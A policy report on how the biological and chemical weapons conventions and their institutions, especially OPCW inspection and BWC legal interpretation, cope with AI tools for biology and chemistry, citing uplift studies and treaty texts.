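# Arms Control Treaties and International Biosecurity Institutions Facing AI

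## The treaties, the agencies and what AI changes

Arms control treaties on weapons of mass destruction commit states to give up or limit biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Alongside these treaties, international agencies inspect factories and reactors, respond to outbreaks, connect police forces and investigate reported use of banned weapons. Most of these treaties and agencies date from the twentieth century, when making such weapons took scarce materials, conspicuous facilities or years of training, and often all three. AI systems now answer expert laboratory questions, propose new proteins and genomes, and direct laboratory robots. Officials in Geneva, The Hague and Vienna, where the main treaty bodies meet, are debating whether the existing institutions can cope with these changes.

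### Four treaties and their neighbours

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is the oldest of the treaties, and about 145 states have joined it. It prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does not ban developing or stockpiling them. Many governments joined while reserving a right to use them in retaliation.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) closed part of that gap. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, and it bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The text only reaffirms the 1925 Protocol's ban on use, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN Office for Disarmament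 Affairs (UNODA), which serves the treaty, counts 189 states parties, meaning countries legally bound by it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), agreed in 1993 and in force since 1997, has 193 parties. It bans making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons, and requires states to destroy their stocks. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

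The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 member states. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

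The four differ far more in their machinery than in their ambitions:

| | Inspectorate | Yearly budget | Science board | Voting rule | Way to investigate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | None | None | None | None; the parties hold no regular meetings | The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which sits outside the treaty |
| BWC | None | Roughly $2 million | None; parties are negotiating one | Consensus | Complaint to the Security Council, where a veto applies; the Secretary-General's Mechanism |
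| CWC | OPCW | Tens of millions of euros | Scientific Advisory Board | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority | OPCW teams |
| NPT | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Hundreds of millions of euros, for the whole IAEA | None under the treaty; the IAEA has expert advisory groups | Consensus at review conferences; the IAEA's board can vote | None for use; the IAEA reports breaches of safeguards to the Security Council |

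In the table, "consensus" means that a text passes only if no state objects. The Secretary-General's Mechanism lets the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, regardless of which treaties the accused state has joined.

The BWC has the fewest resources of the regimes in the table. Its parties jointly fund their meetings and a small Geneva office, the Implementation Support Unit, and their shares are tiny. UNODA estimates that Eritrea would owe $21 a year on joining and that Israel, which would pay the most of the eight states outside the convention, would owe $11,922. Most of the worry about AI concerns biology, which puts the BWC under more pressure than the other regimes.

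Several bodies without a disarmament treaty of their own also have a role. The UN Security Council can investigate complaints under the BWC, and in 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, before the NPT, uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to outbreaks under health regulations that apply whatever an outbreak's origin. Its members are still negotiating a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Interpol makes no arrests itself, but it links the police forces of 196 countries and trains them to handle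 biological and chemical cases.

These related institutions do not fill the gaps shown in the table. WHO's specialists could help to explain a suspicious outbreak, for instance, but *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, states that such expert information does not amount to a finding that a state has broken the BWC.

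### Why the checks follow physical things

Negotiators based their checks on physical objects that a weapons programme could not do without and an inspector could hope to find. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and only large, costly plants can make either. Inspectors can weigh the material and compare the result with the state's records. Chemical weapons need precursors (the ingredients from which a plant makes the final agent), so the CWC lists chemicals of concern, requires states to declare plants that handle them in quantity, and provides for inspections.

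Living agents fit this model badly. They occur in nature and they multiply, so inspectors learn little from the amount in a freezer on the day they visit, and the equipment that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a more dangerous organism. The BWC has no verification system. Proposals for one have relied on lists of pathogens and visits to facilities. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) judges both increasingly inadequate now that AI and new biotechnologies have widened the range of possible threats.

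Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that both conventions prohibit agents according to the purpose for which someone holds them (lawyers call this the general purpose criterion), so it makes no difference whether AI helped to produce them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, likewise finds the BWC's definition resilient. It identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving intent and the resulting lack of verification. If that is right, AI should do more to complicate verification than to weaken the prohibition.

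### Four changes

AI makes expertise easier to get. Earlier weapons programmes depended on people with hands-on experience, who were few, slow to train and fairly easy to notice when someone recruited them. Every treaty benefited from this scarcity, even though none counted these people. An AI model that helps a beginner plan an experiment, or explains why one failed, provides some of the help that used to require a colleague.

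AI also helps to design agents that do not exist in nature. Biological AI models, which learn from biological data to predict or design sequences, proteins or genomes, are used mainly in medicine and are widely available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. In an early example from chemistry, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Sundaram records doubts about that episode, since many toxins are already well known and the model did not consider whether the molecules would be stable. Even so, a control list of named agents cannot include agents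 that have not yet been conceived.

AI systems can now run parts of a laboratory. In tests that Chan and colleagues review, scripts written by a language model directed a liquid-handling robot that assembled DNA correctly, and another system grew and maintained cells about as well as people do by hand. Such automation shrinks the trained team that an inspector or an intelligence service might once have noticed, and the person directing the work can be in a different country from the equipment.

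The last of the four changes could help inspectors. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) describes a December 2023 meeting at which BWC delegates acknowledged that open-source monitoring and microbial forensics (tracing a microbe to its source) may now offer capabilities they lacked around 2000, when the last attempt at a verification system failed. AI could sift far more of this data than a small secretariat can. According to SIPRI, the United States invited other countries in 2025 to join an AI verification initiative for the BWC. This change is the least tested of the four. No treaty body has yet caught a violator with AI, and member states have been willing to accept less verification than the technology could make possible.

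### How strong the evidence is in late 2026

The most careful test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

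The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by statistically significant margins, and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The tasks were also easier than a real project, since the organisers supplied the materials and equipment.

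The models tested were also from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder tasks and found that the AI had often given wrong advice at a step that required no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 began the lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. That 41% success rate at the hands-on stage is much higher than the headline result suggests, although the 29 may have been the abler participants. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

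AI has a large effect on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with one set of long-form virology questions as the exception. How reassuring the gap between computer and laboratory work should be is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. No trial has directly tested this expert judgement, but the reanalysis of the 2025 trial points the same way.

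Developers' own ratings are a second kind of evidence. OpenAI grades its models on a scale of biological and chemical risk. "High" means, roughly, that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" covers help towards dangerous new ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, said the company would treat that product as High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same biological and chemical rating for both GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two, seems some way from inventing threats by itself. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes two pandemic scientists, invited by OpenAI to probe the model, who found that it struggled to combine known ideas into novel threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*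 (2026), based on outside testing, called the model highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

These ratings deserve some weight, since a company gains little by calling its own product hazardous. But the company also sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides when a model has crossed the threshold. One new test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, and OpenAI says it does not yet know what score should cause concern. None of the treaty bodies in the table takes part in this process.

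Evidence about what AI can design has changed fastest. According to Sundaram's summary of their March 2025 report, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing tools could design toxins and other simple molecules but could not create or modify a pathogen. Six months later, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory.

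The phage work does not overturn the Academies' conclusion about human disease. The phages were based on a small and very well-studied natural template, and later work that Chan and colleagues describe found that the method succeeds only for sequences close to known ones. No published study has shown an AI-designed human pathogen, and a new sequence is far from being an agent that can infect people and spread among them. The developers of Evo 2, one of the two models involved, kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data, though another team has since shown that further training can restore some of what the exclusion removed. Someone must still make the DNA for any design and test it, which leaves governments a place to intervene.

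The evidence indicates that the models researchers have tested in laboratory trials add a real but modest risk, but there is considerable uncertainty about the models now on sale. The trials take months to run and longer to publish, so the best evidence will probably always describe models that people have stopped using. Treaty bodies are even slower, and the parties to the BWC usually hold a review conference, where they assess the treaty and decide its further work, only every five years. The next is due in 2027.

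On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Working Group preparing recommendations for that conference that technology "is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", in a speech covered by Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. This is hard to dispute in general, but institutional capacity includes several quite different functions. A ban based on purpose may cover a pathogen designed by software without any new wording. Inspectors who count precursors or visit plants have a harder time when the decisive step happens on a rented server, and a science review that reports every five years will miss several generations of models. Outbreak response works in much the same way however the microbe was designed. Which of these functions can cope with the four changes, either as they stand or with repairs that states might agree to?

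## Whether the bans cover AI models and digital designs

The bans are better suited to AI than any of the institutions' other functions, because they apply whatever tools a state uses. Cases are harder when nobody has made anything physical or when a private company supplied the help. Whether the bans cover these cases depends on the exact wording of a few clauses, which differs between the two treaties.

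### The clauses

The BWC's main prohibitions are in Articles I and III. The CWC's are in Article I, which relies on definitions in Article II.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Banned materials | Biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless the purpose is a permitted one and the types and quantities fit it |
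| Banned equipment | Weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict | Munitions and devices specifically designed to harm through toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them |
| Banned acts | Developing, producing, stockpiling, otherwise acquiring, retaining, transferring | The same acts, plus use and military preparations for use |
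| Banned help | Assisting, encouraging or inducing "any State, group of States or international organizations" | Assisting, encouraging or inducing "anyone" |

Only states can breach these clauses, but both treaties require their parties to pass national laws that apply to companies and terrorist groups.

Both clauses in the row on equipment cover equipment for using a weapon, such as a spray tank, rather than for inventing or making one. A program written to plan the hostile release of an aerosol might therefore qualify under the BWC, but a model that designs proteins would not. The CWC defines production plants separately, but that definition depends on chemicals physically flowing through the equipment.

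### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties define what they ban by purpose rather than by a list of names. Under this general purpose criterion, the ban covers every relevant agent or chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit it. The BWC permits "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The CWC permits peaceful industry, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, military activities that do not exploit toxicity, and law enforcement. A hospital can therefore keep tiny amounts of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but no government could justify stockpiling kilograms of it for that purpose.

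Because the test concerns reasons and amounts, it applies to a substance as soon as someone makes it. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the Novichoks were not on the CWC's schedules, the lists that determine what states declare and inspectors check. The CWC already banned them as weapons, and its parties added them to the schedules the following year. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the Geneva meetings, draws the same conclusion for undiscovered pathogens and toxins. Guthrie adds that diplomats rarely mention the test directly.

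Commentators often call this criterion an intent-based definition. That description fits the CWC, which refers to what the chemicals are "intended for", better than it fits the BWC. A state breaches Article I of the BWC by holding agents of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so an accuser can in principle argue from what the state holds without proving intent. Digital work involves no quantities of agents, and this is the main way AI weakens the criterion.

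### A genome sequence on a server

A government could store the complete genome of a dangerous virus as a text file. The file would not be a microbe or a toxin, and it could not infect anyone.

The best argument for treating a digital design as a banned item comes from the BWC's review conferences. In 2006 the parties declared that Article I covers artificially created agents "as well as their components", according to the text reproduced in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011). Alexanian, Berman and colleagues use similar language in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* to conclude that the treaty covers DNA and RNA made by machine. They rely on the words "method of production" and the treaty's stated aim of completely excluding the use of biological agents as weapons. This seems right for molecules,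 which are physical parts of an agent, but the argument is much harder to extend to the data the machine works from, because the data only describe those parts.

Treating the file as prohibited would also conflict with Article X, which gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. Vaccine developers use the same sequences that a weapons programme would.

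The file can still be part of a breach. If the government intends to build the virus as a weapon, obtaining and editing the sequence is a step in developing it. If it sends the file to another government to help with that government's weapon, it violates Article III, which bans assistance "in any way" and so covers help that involves no physical transfer. Both breaches depend on the purpose of the state holding or sending the file. A state is not responsible for a sequence simply because a private company stores it on a server in its territory.

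### A laboratory that designs poisons and makes none

The word "develop" is harder to interpret. Neither treaty defines it. Both list it separately from "produce", so development must begin before production does. But neither treaty bans research as such. Research becomes development somewhere between an idea and a prototype, and the texts do not specify where.

The 2022 experiment that used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules broke neither treaty. The treaties do not directly bind the company involved, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Its researchers ran the search for a clearly peaceful purpose, to inform an arms control conference hosted by the Swiss government, and they synthesised none of the molecules.

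The legal position changes if a defence ministry runs the same software. A ministry that uses it to find a new nerve agent for its army has begun to develop a chemical weapon. If the breach started only with synthesis, the ban on developing chemical weapons would add almost nothing to the ban on producing them. The CWC's ban on military preparations to use chemical weapons, which has no equivalent in the BWC, might also apply. But the CWC permits the search if the ministry wants to know which future agents its gas masks must stop, because that purpose is protective. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, finds that such tools could help OPCW to anticipate threats missing from the schedules, but could equally reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical.

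The two ministries could have identical files. If they held physical stocks, the amounts would help to tell them apart, since a few grams are plausible for testing masks and several tonnes are not. A list of molecules has no such amount, so an accuser would have to rely on circumstances, such as whether the laboratory reports to a weapons command or what its staff planned to do with the results.

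In a paper excerpted in Law in Action, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who ran the 2022 experiment, worried that an adversarial state could take their idea "to the next logical step". On the reading given here, a state that repeated the search to arm itself would breach the CWC before it took that step. This reading is the better one, but no international court has ruled on when computer work becomes development under either treaty.

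### A biological model with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Suppose a company does this with a biological AI model built for medicine.

The model is not an agent, and nobody designed it for hostile use, so it is not a banned item. For the same reason, offering it for public download does not breach the BWC's ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which applies only to the agents and equipment that Article I describes. Even a tool built expressly to create toxins would probably not be banned, because it would be equipment for designing a toxin rather than for using one. Such tools exist, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. A state that built one for a weapons programme would still be developing a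 weapon, even if the software itself were not banned.

Publishing the model might not count as assistance, because an open release usually has no identifiable recipient whose plans anyone could know. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that helps another to break the law is responsible if it knows the circumstances. Applied to the treaties, that rule would require the state to know what the recipient was planning, although the treaties' ban on assisting "in any way" leaves some room for a stricter reading. The 2006 review conference called on parties to authorise relevant transfers only when the intended use is permitted, and it is hard to see how an official could apply that to an anonymous download.

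Either treaty applies to the company's conduct only if that conduct counts as the state's, so the company's own purpose matters little. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the usual tests in 2001. A private firm's act counts as the state's if the state directs or controls the act, gives the firm governmental powers under which it acts, or later adopts the act as its own. A research grant or a business licence would not normally be enough. If a ministry ordered the release so that a particular foreign weapons programme could use the model, the ministry would be assisting that programme.

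Article IV of the BWC does require a state to take "any necessary measures" to stop people under its jurisdiction from developing biological weapons, so a government could breach that duty by failing to act, even if it isn't responsible for the release itself. Alexanian and colleagues argue that this duty extends to controls on synthetic DNA, as long as they leave peaceful uses alone. A similar argument could support limits on the most dangerous models, but it would be weaker because Article I covers the DNA and not the model. No review conference has adopted that argument.

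### A chatbot and a would-be attacker

The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that general-purpose AI systems can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins and can troubleshoot laboratory errors, and that safeguards against this remain imperfect. Suppose a commercial chatbot gives such help to someone planning an attack.

A chatbot's answer is not a weapon, and any hostile purpose is the user's, because the chatbot is not a legal person whose intent could count. If the user then makes a biological agent for that purpose, no quantity of it has a peaceful justification, and dealing with the person who made it is a matter for national criminal law.

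The two treaties' assistance clauses differ in whom they cover. The CWC bans states from assisting "anyone", including a lone attacker. Article III of the BWC mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations, although UNODA's web page summarising the treaty, *Biological Weapons Convention*, also uses the word "anyone". On a literal reading, a state would breach the CWC if its intelligence officer coached a terrorist group in making a nerve agent. If the officer instead coached the group in growing a pathogen and handed nothing over, the BWC's assistance clause would not apply. The 2006 conference declared that Article III covers recipients at the "sub-national" level, which supports applying it to transfers to terrorist groups, but less clearly to advice. Resolution 1540 closes most of the gap by forbidding states to support such groups in any form.

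None of this makes a government responsible for a private company's chatbot. The tests for state control of a company are the same as for an open model, and ordinary regulation does not meet them. If a state agency ran the chatbot, the chatbot's answers would be easier to treat as the state's conduct, but the agency would probably still have to know what the user was planning for its help to count as unlawful assistance.

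Chatbots and design tools are also becoming harder to tell apart. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes developers connecting chatbots to design software so that users can ask for a molecule in plain language. If a government weapons scientist makes such a request, it amounts to development by the scientist's state, and the company is an unwitting supplier.

### What the review conferences have settled

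The BWC parties have tried to keep the ban current through declarations at their review conferences. In 1996 they mentioned applications of genome studies. In 2006 they declared that Article I covers all new science and technology, both in biology and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", a phrase broad enough to include computer science. They repeated the 2006 statement in 2011.

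These declarations can settle doubts about the treaty's existing words, but they cannot add a category that those words do not cover. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, requires an interpreter to take account of any later agreement between the parties on what their treaty means. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference decision, even one adopted by consensus, can be such an agreement if the parties actually agreed on the substance. But a review conference cannot amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

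Alexanian and colleagues cite these declarations but also offer arguments that do not depend on them. They point out that lawyers read broad, open-ended terms in the light of later technology, and that the International Court of Justice did so in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it held that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use. This is a strong answer to any government that claims the BWC has nothing to do with AI. It does not help much with the defence ministry's list of molecules, because accepting that the treaty applies to AI does not establish when design counts as development.

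### Whether to redefine biological weapons

NTI's INTENT framework makes the case well for leaving the definition alone. It argues that the present definition covers AI-designed pathogens and automated laboratories because they still involve biological agents, and that states need a practical way to apply it. The framework would rate each facility from one to four on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and openness. Missing safeguards would count against a laboratory, and nobody would have to prove what its staff intended.

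That would help with physical laboratories but less with purely computational ones, because the framework measures technical risk by the agents a facility holds and how it contains them. Its questions about oversight and openness would still apply. NTI also concedes that a broad definition can lead to disputes over what counts as an agent. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect from an aircraft in 1996, Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the BWC did not cover insects. Whether the treaty covers a digital file would be at least as open to dispute.

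In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) propose adding "digital systems, computer code" to the list of weapons and equipment, where these are designed to produce or activate harmful agents, or to disrupt critical biological supplies, for hostile purposes. They would also extend the definition of an agent to include microbes that attack materials such as steel and concrete.

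Some of the feared misuses are already illegal. In one example, a hacker alters an order at a DNA synthesis company so that the machine makes DNA encoding a toxin. If a state did this, the Biological Weapons Convention would cover the result, because Article I applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The Convention arguably also covers microbes bred to eat pipelines, since Article I does not require an agent to cause disease, although the 2006 declaration mentions only humans, animals and plants.

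Another example, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, does lie outside the treaty. It stopped vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months but involved no biological agent. Bringing such attacks into the BWC would turn it partly into a treaty on protecting the drug industry. That is a large change to make through an agreed understanding, the route Borkar and colleagues propose. Iran submitted a paper on a related idea, prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, to the Working Group in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

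The new wording might make the state laboratory's toxin designs banned items in their own right. It would not affect the open model or the commercial chatbot, because nobody designed either for a hostile purpose. An accuser would still have to prove what the code was for.

In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, argues that a weapon may now be a workflow of data, design tools and DNA synthesis rather than an object, and that the BWC can prohibit the product without covering the steps that lead to it. This overstates the gap, because the BWC also bans development, but "development" has no agreed meaning for work of this kind. Giordano proposes an annex that the parties would update regularly, with a shared vocabulary and agreed signs of suspicious activity based on process and scale. Such an annex would suit the hard cases better than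 a new definition would.

The chemical side has shown little interest in changing the definitions. The recommendations of OPCW's working group fall under monitoring AI, outreach, verification, staff readiness and help for member states, with no heading for changes to the definitions. The group worries that automation could alter the traditional signs of weapons-related work, which are the evidence that the general purpose criterion depends on.

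The 2027 BWC review conference could make a modest fix by declaring that designing an agent for hostile purposes counts as development even if nobody makes it, and that Article III covers help to anyone. The first declaration would interpret a word already in the treaty. The second would stretch the text of Article III, which lists whom a state must not assist, and might need an amendment. Either would require consensus, so a single government that preferred the ambiguity could block it.

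## How chemical weapons inspection works, and what AI does to it

The CWC bans every toxic chemical that a state holds as a weapon, but OPCW inspectors visit only plants that governments have declared, and check them mainly against lists of chemicals. This approach keeps inspections manageable and lets companies know what to expect, but it leaves a gap between what the treaty forbids and what anyone monitors. AI tools that propose new toxic molecules, or new ways of making known ones, could widen that gap, although inspectors might use some of the same tools to narrow it.

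### Lists, declarations and visits

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, according to how useful they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | Typical contents | Yearly output that normally triggers a declaration | Inspections in 2025 |
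|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin, VX and ricin | Almost any, apart from less than 100 grams for research or medicine | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest commercial uses, including many precursors | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Bulk industrial chemicals with a history as weapons or precursors, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 10 |
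| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

Each state has a national authority that collects figures from companies and sends declarations to The Hague every year. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 sites, more than 4,000 of them in the table's last row. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025. At that pace, inspectors would visit an average plant in the last row about once in thirty years. The actual frequency varies because the treaty requires the OPCW's staff (its Technical Secretariat) to consider geography and what they know about each plant when they choose sites.

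Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Schedule 3 plants and those in the unlisted category get five days' notice and a visit of about one day. Inspectors tour the site, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs that anyone has made a Schedule 1 chemical.

Inspectors can also take samples. The usual instrument separates a mixture into its components, breaks each component into fragments and compares the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with a reference library. If a sample leaves the site, it must be analysed by at least two OPCW-designated laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that status.

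All of this depends on a government declaring the site. For undeclared sites, the treaty allows challenge inspections, which any state party can request at any location in another state party. The 41-state Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the team enters.

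No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would risk the embarrassment of finding nothing, and might face a request in return. Decades of disuse have probably made governments more reluctant, since the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. The Secretariat cannot act in their place. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, and that the matter rested with the member states.

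### Illegal but unmonitored

In 2018 the Novichoks were already illegal as weapons but were not on any schedule, so the checks on listed chemicals did not apply to them. The drafters had reduced this problem by listing some agents as families, so a small change to a sarin-like molecule does not always take it off the list. The rules for other chemical plants also help, because they cover large producers whatever the product. But these rules apply only from tens or hundreds of tonnes of production, and the inspectors' specific task in those plants is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, not to look for unlisted agents.

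In February 2026, five European governments announced that, according to their own investigations, someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s, originally in the hope of finding a new painkiller. Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules, although the Director-General describes it as more toxic than VX, which is a scheduled chemical. The Director-General replied to the five governments that the CWC bans such a use whether the toxin is natural or synthetic. But no list-based check could have detected it beforehand.

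The schedules can change, but slowly. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the existence of the Novichok nerve agents in 1992 and later published their structures. About twenty years after his 1992 disclosure, the OPCW's science advisers still said they had too little information to comment on the agents. Governments acted only after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1 that October, and Russia made a rival proposal. The parties adopted versions of both in November 2019, adding four entries that cover Novichoks and a group of carbamate nerve agents. The entries took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

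The change took 27 months, even with the pressure created by a notorious attack. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment took hours. Even if few of its candidates would work as weapons, the contrast suggests that adding entries faster is not a promising answer to AI. Listing a compound also publishes its structure, which is a reason to be wary of listing agents that nobody has yet made.

### The advisory board and its AI group

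The CWC's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Director-General appoints them from candidates nominated by member states, for three-year terms renewable once. The Board reports to the Director-General, who responds formally and passes the advice to governments. The written reply to the Board's April 2025 session, for example, was published within about two months (OPCW, 2025). The Board also prepares a survey of science for the review conference held every five years, and can set up temporary groups with outside experts. It cannot change a schedule or an inspection rule.

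The Board recommended monitoring AI in 2018 and held a workshop on it in 2022. In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on the subject in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 states parties. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), the meeting stressed that every region should have access to AI's benefits.

By then the Director-General had announced a temporary working group on AI. Its 15 members, from 14 states parties, worked through 2025 and met in The Hague and Shanghai. They had to establish what new things AI makes possible in chemistry, what might reveal its misuse, and which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt. The OPCW published their report in March 2026.

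### What the group found

The group's findings on synthesis-planning software matter most directly for the lists. This software works backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can obtain, a process called retrosynthesis. The group concluded that such tools reduce the time and skill needed to find a workable route, and that some suppliers do little or nothing to verify their users. Controls on precursors are most useful when there are only a few practical routes to an agent, and the software might find others that start from unscheduled chemicals. Someone would still have to buy the materials, make the reactions work and survive handling the product.

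Toxicity prediction has also improved. The group cites a study in which models covering 190,000 chemicals averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine standard toxicity tests, while repeated animal tests gave the same result 81% of the time. That is impressive for screening ordinary chemicals, but weaker evidence about an unfamiliar nerve agent, because the models may have few similar compounds to learn from. A toxicity score also does not show that anyone can make, store or spread the substance.

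Among automated laboratories, the group distinguishes cloud laboratories, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, from self-driving laboratories, where software also chooses the next experiment. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Customers of a cloud laboratory don't need to handle the chemicals or own the equipment, so purchase records, which investigators have long relied on, would reveal only part of their activity.

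The members did not think this danger was imminent. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records their view that automated synthesis was still largely a research tool, and that working with toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise. They also heard from On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software can guide non-experts through making medicines on small modular equipment. A six-month pilot delivered about 12,000 doses, though members noted that experts still had to design the process. The output of such equipment would probably fall far below the tonnage thresholds for unlisted chemicals, so the present rules might miss these sites even if they became common.

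AI could also help inspectors identify compounds they have never seen. A reference library of spectra covers only a fraction of known molecules, and a new agent will match nothing in it. Models can now predict the spectrum of a molecule that nobody has made, which would let the OPCW compare a suspicious sample with hypothetical agents as well as known ones. Other models attempt the reverse, proposing a structure from a spectrum.

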